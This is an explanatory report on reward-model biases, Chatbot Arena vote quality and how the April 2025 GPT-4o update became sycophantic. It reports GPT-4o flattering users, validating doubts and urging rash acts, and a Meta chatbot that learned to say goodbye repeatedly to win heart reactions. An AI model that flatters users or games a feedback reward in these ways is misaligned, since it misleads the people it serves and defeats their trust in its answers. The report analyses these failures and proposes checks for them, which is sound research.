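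In a test closer to actual use, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new math problems. Correcting for length raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less.

### Why sycophancy resists correction

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Among the newer models, the Allen Institute's had the highest rate, at 58%.

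Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one benchmark, it lowered the 8B Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, its agreement with users who suggested the correct answer fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on math problems, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

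This is likely because the reward models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal representations to tell the two apart had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Agreement is sycophantic when the user is wrong, so a correction has to depend on the facts of each question.

Fein and colleagues also describe reward models' preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to correction. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence for resistance is weaker here. Removing one direction lowered a classifier's AUROC for recognizing style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, but the paper doesn't report how this correction affects the rewards.

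### When a correction goes too far

Length sometimes carries information, so correcting for it can remove too much. The newer reward models penalized verbosity in math, but on RewardBench 2 their scores still rose with length. Correcting the Allen Institute's model for its penalty in math strengthened the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. A single correction for length can therefore help on one kind of task and overcorrect on another.

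Poor measurement can also lead to over-correction. Reber and colleagues found much larger length effects when they simply compared long and short responses than when they rewrote responses twice. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of those simple comparisons. In their tests, a reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it first appeared to, and may have started penalizing complexity.

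Even an accurately measured correction can have side effects once a language model trains on the new reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyze a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution. Removing a length bonus of 1 then changes the average of any other feature j by

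−(covariance of length and feature j in the starting model's responses) / β

Accuracy falls if the starting model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, and confidence rises if its longer answers tend to be less confident. Lamparth and colleagues call the second kind of shift reward bias substitution when it brings no overall improvement.

They tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from Skywork-Reward-V2. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens.

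| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. Reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty further increases the reward for leaving hedges out. The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers may also have omitted useful reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

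Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark based only on a fixed set of responses can reliably rule out such failures. The same reward model and correction can improve one starting model and harm another, even though the benchmark results are identical, because the features are correlated differently in the two models' responses. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to rule out both over-correction and a shift to another bias.

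They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select from those models' responses, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. These measurements can reveal a shift to another bias, but only among the measured features.

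## Feedback from users: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

After releasing a model, developers can also collect judgments from the people who use it. Users supply far more feedback than paid annotators, and they know what they wanted from an answer. But they have no training or guidelines, and the developer doesn't know why they vote as they do. Some compare two answers carefully, while others click one just to move on. Users also write their own prompts, so two users rarely judge the same responses. That rules out kappa, the Dawid–Skene method and any other check that needs overlapping labels.

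### Rechecking votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena, ranks language models by visitors' votes between answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can also call a tie or mark both answers as bad, and they learn the models' names only after voting. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that about 90,000 people cast about 240,000 votes between April 2023 and January 2024. That averages fewer than three votes per person, far too few to estimate an individual voter's reliability.

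To check the votes, the researchers took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the answers blind and checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per battle. The kappa values below are rough calculations from the paper's agreement and win rates, not figures the paper reports. They assume that every judgment named a winner.

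| Judges compared | Agreement, Llama battles | Approximate kappa | Agreement, GPT-3.5 battles | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.15 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude from the 72% to 83% agreement that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles no matter who judged them, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo would have matched the experts in 82.5% to 89.4% of battles, more often than the real voters did.

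The recheck is better evidence for the ranking than for individual votes. Voters and experts agreed on which model was stronger, but voters saw a smaller difference. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama in 81% of battles according to voters and in 87% to 89% according to the experts. Random voting errors would make the difference between models look smaller. If the experts were right, errors in about 9% of the Llama battles and 13% of the GPT-3.5 battles would explain the gap between voters and experts.

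Voters' mistakes may not all be random, however. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If voters overlook errors more often in fluent or confident answers, more votes won't correct the result. Chiang and colleagues also expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and they did not study safety. LMArena's voters later turned out to favor unsafe answers over refusals.

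### How many careless votes it takes to change a ranking

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by replacing some of 55,000 published Arena votes with random ones. They tracked the positions of three models among 64:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
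| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Random votes pull all win rates toward 50%, which by itself would barely change the order. Most of the movement was probably chance, because the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data and many models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores. By October 2024 the Arena had collected about 2 million votes. With 36 times as much data on the same models, chance fluctuations would be about a sixth as large.

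Careless votes would harm a reward model trained on the data less than they harm the ranking. If 10% of votes are random, about 5% of labels are reversed, and in Wu's simulations, reversing 10% lowered accuracy by less than a point. Nobody knows the real share of careless votes. Zhao and colleagues also showed that people trying to promote a particular model can raise its rank with a similarly small share of the votes.

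Careless votes are hard to remove because they resemble honest votes on closely matched answers. Suppose 52% of careful voters prefer one answer and 48% the other. Someone flipping a coin would have to vote on about 2,400 such pairs before their 50% rate could be clearly distinguished from 52%. The Arena makes careless voters harder to detect by showing evenly matched models more often, which helps it rank them with fewer votes.

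Low agreement doesn't identify careless people either. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged specific qualities, such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter based on agreement would have treated them much like people who voted at random.

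Chiang and colleagues had tried a different filter, which compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same two models and flags people who make too many unusual choices. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" 100 times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users (52%) and one ordinary user. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, which appears to be the share of flagged people who were anomalous rather than the share of anomalous users who were flagged.

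### Estimating care from choices between unequal models

Careless voting is easier to detect when one answer is usually better. If careful people choose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time, about a dozen votes begin to distinguish them from people who choose at random. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. To detect careless voters in products like this, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models known to differ in quality.

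Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model's answer, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin flips to 1 for full care. Then

P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

With μ at 80%, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses the stronger model 65% of the time. The method needs neither overlapping labels nor gold questions. In its simplest form, it assumes one attentive and one casual group of users and works as follows:

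1. Start with a guess at the size of each group and its attentiveness.
2. For each user, calculate the probability of belonging to the attentive group, given how often he or she chose the stronger model.
3. Re-estimate the size of the attentive group as the average of these probabilities. Re-estimate each group's attentiveness as (s − 0.5) / (μ − 0.5), where s is the share of the group's votes that went to the stronger model. As in the Dawid–Skene method, each user counts in proportion to the probability of belonging to the group.
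4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, then keep only the labels from users who are probably attentive.

Suppose 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98, the rest have 0.2, and μ is 80%. The two groups then choose the stronger model 79% and 56% of the time. After 50 comparisons, the probability that a user is attentive depends on the number of votes for the stronger model:

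| Votes for the stronger model, out of 50 | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 40 | Over 99.9% |
| 34 | 75% |
| 30 | 4% |

The votes alone can't determine both μ and η. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or mostly guessing with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. A small error in that estimate does little harm if μ is the same for everyone, because it hardly affects how users rank against one another.

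But μ may vary with what people ask. Suppose a careful user has a μ of 60% because her questions are easy enough for the weaker model to answer almost as well. If the developer assumes 80%, her estimated attentiveness is 0.33 and the filter may discard her labels. A user with unusual taste who prefers the weaker model's style has the same problem. Cai and Li propose grouping users by topic, or using a reward model to estimate μ for each person.

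They tested the filter with simulated users. A reward model from the Skywork project played the fully attentive user, and coin flips replaced some of its choices. The simulation had 400 users with about 50 comparisons each, and the filter kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often a Qwen model trained with DPO beat its starting version:

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All labels | After filtering | Filtering with true attentiveness known |
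|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As the formula predicts, filtering brought no gain when the two models were equal. In seven other comparisons that varied the model, the prompts and the mix of users, it raised the win rate by 1 to 8 points. The attentive users' choices and the win rates both came from the same reward model, so the results show that the filter recovers a preference hidden by random clicks, but not that real users' preferences are worth recovering.

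The filter also can't detect a bias that attentive users share. If the stronger model flatters users more than the weaker one, someone who always votes for the more flattering answer will look highly attentive.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect less information than a vote between two answers, because the user sees only one answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

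OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release, explains how the company trained and reviewed the model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response, and their weights shape the result. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

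The review before release had several parts:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Designed mainly to detect direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests, which gave the update to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |

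OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

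News reports describe a more explicit internal warning than OpenAI does. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article syndicated in Khaleej Times, four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the Times's reporting, adds that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

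In both versions, favorable user data outweighed the experts' doubts. The versions differ on whether the experts had identified the problem. If they had, OpenAI mainly needed to give them more authority, but if they had only a vague sense that something was wrong, it also needed a better test.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account is more careful about causes:

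| Claim | How OpenAI presents it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As fact |
| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | As something it believes |
| User ratings amplified the shift toward agreeable answers | As likely |
| ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

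The suspected mechanism is plausible, because a moderate change in the weights of the reward signals could make training increase flattery instead of reducing it. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a plain one, while the user signal scores it 1 point above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2. If it has 60%, flattery raises the reward by 0.1. With the drift penalty β at 0.05, as in the Reddit project, ideal training would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by about 1/55 in the first case and by about 7 in the second.

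To confirm the mechanism, OpenAI could have retrained the update without the new signal and compared the two models. Neither account describes such an experiment.

### Hearts, goodbyes and helpfulness

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

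| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The models learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages were unclear. Both trained versions also became more cheerful. Length hardly changed, so a check for length bias would not have detected these changes.

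The heart model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react positively to refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The reward model predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The errors came from using hearts as a measure of quality. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and it came with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

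This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding user reactions can make a model too eager to please. The evidence is indirect, because Meta used hearts instead of thumbs and measured cheerfulness rather than agreement with false or harmful ideas.

### Why a larger user test would not have helped

An A/B test averages out users' random clicks but amplifies a preference they share, as a majority vote among annotators does. If 55% of users prefer a flattering answer to an equally informative plain one, the flattering answer would win a majority about 82% of the time in a test with 100 users and more than 99.9% with 1,000.

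OpenAI's A/B tests also used part of the same feedback signal as training. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. For the same reason, adding labels from the same people in MultiPref could not show how much of a shared preference was legitimate.

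Users may be especially poor judges of flattery because they are the ones being flattered. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people chose the sycophantic response only about half the time, but they were judging replies to someone else's opinions. A ChatGPT user who shares a business plan may sincerely rate an enthusiastic reply as helpful, then find out months later that the plan had an obvious flaw, which the rating doesn't reflect.

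Tracking users for longer helps only if the later measure isn't affected by the same bias. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users of the HH version reportedly came back more often, so a measure based on return visits would have favored it too. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction. This could show a developer which behavior a model is exploiting, as long as at least one of the behaviors declines when the answers get worse.

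Comparing two groups of evaluators can reveal a bias that only one of them has. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a chatbot built for social conversation, reports such a case. Version 12 received higher reward-model scores than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from public users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal users. After release, average engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large gap between the two figures, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. But they judge success by engagement, so this check would not catch flattery that keeps people talking.

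### Checks that could have caught the problem

A developer can test for sycophancy directly, without relying on whether users enjoy the answers. As in Fein and colleagues' tests of reward models, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the developer counts how often the language model agrees. If the old model agreed on 10% of 500 questions and the updated model on 20%, the difference would be more than four standard errors. The test takes little enough compute to run on every update.

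The test has to cover more than facts and stock phrases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes surface sycophancy, such as "you're right that", from a deeper kind in which the model builds arguments for the user's view and leaves out evidence against it. Many of the problems with GPT-4o, such as encouraging anger or rash decisions, involved no false statement. Detecting them requires longer conversations in which a user proposes something unwise, rated by judges who have no stake in the proposal.

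The test should also include an absolute standard, because comparing an update only with its predecessor misses flaws they share. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

Some expert testers had already noticed that something was wrong, so their judgment could have stopped the release without any new test, but they lacked the power to block it. OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its review, give hands-on testing more weight, offer an optional early testing phase for some updates, and publish fuller release notes that list known limitations.

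If experts have a veto, a small group can block a model because it mistakes its own taste for a defect, and engineers can do little with a report that a model feels "off". OpenAI could reduce both problems by having testers compare the old and new models without knowing which is which, and asking them specific questions, such as whether the model challenged a bad idea. If most testers had independently reported that the April update challenged bad ideas less often, OpenAI would have had a specific finding to weigh against the A/B results.
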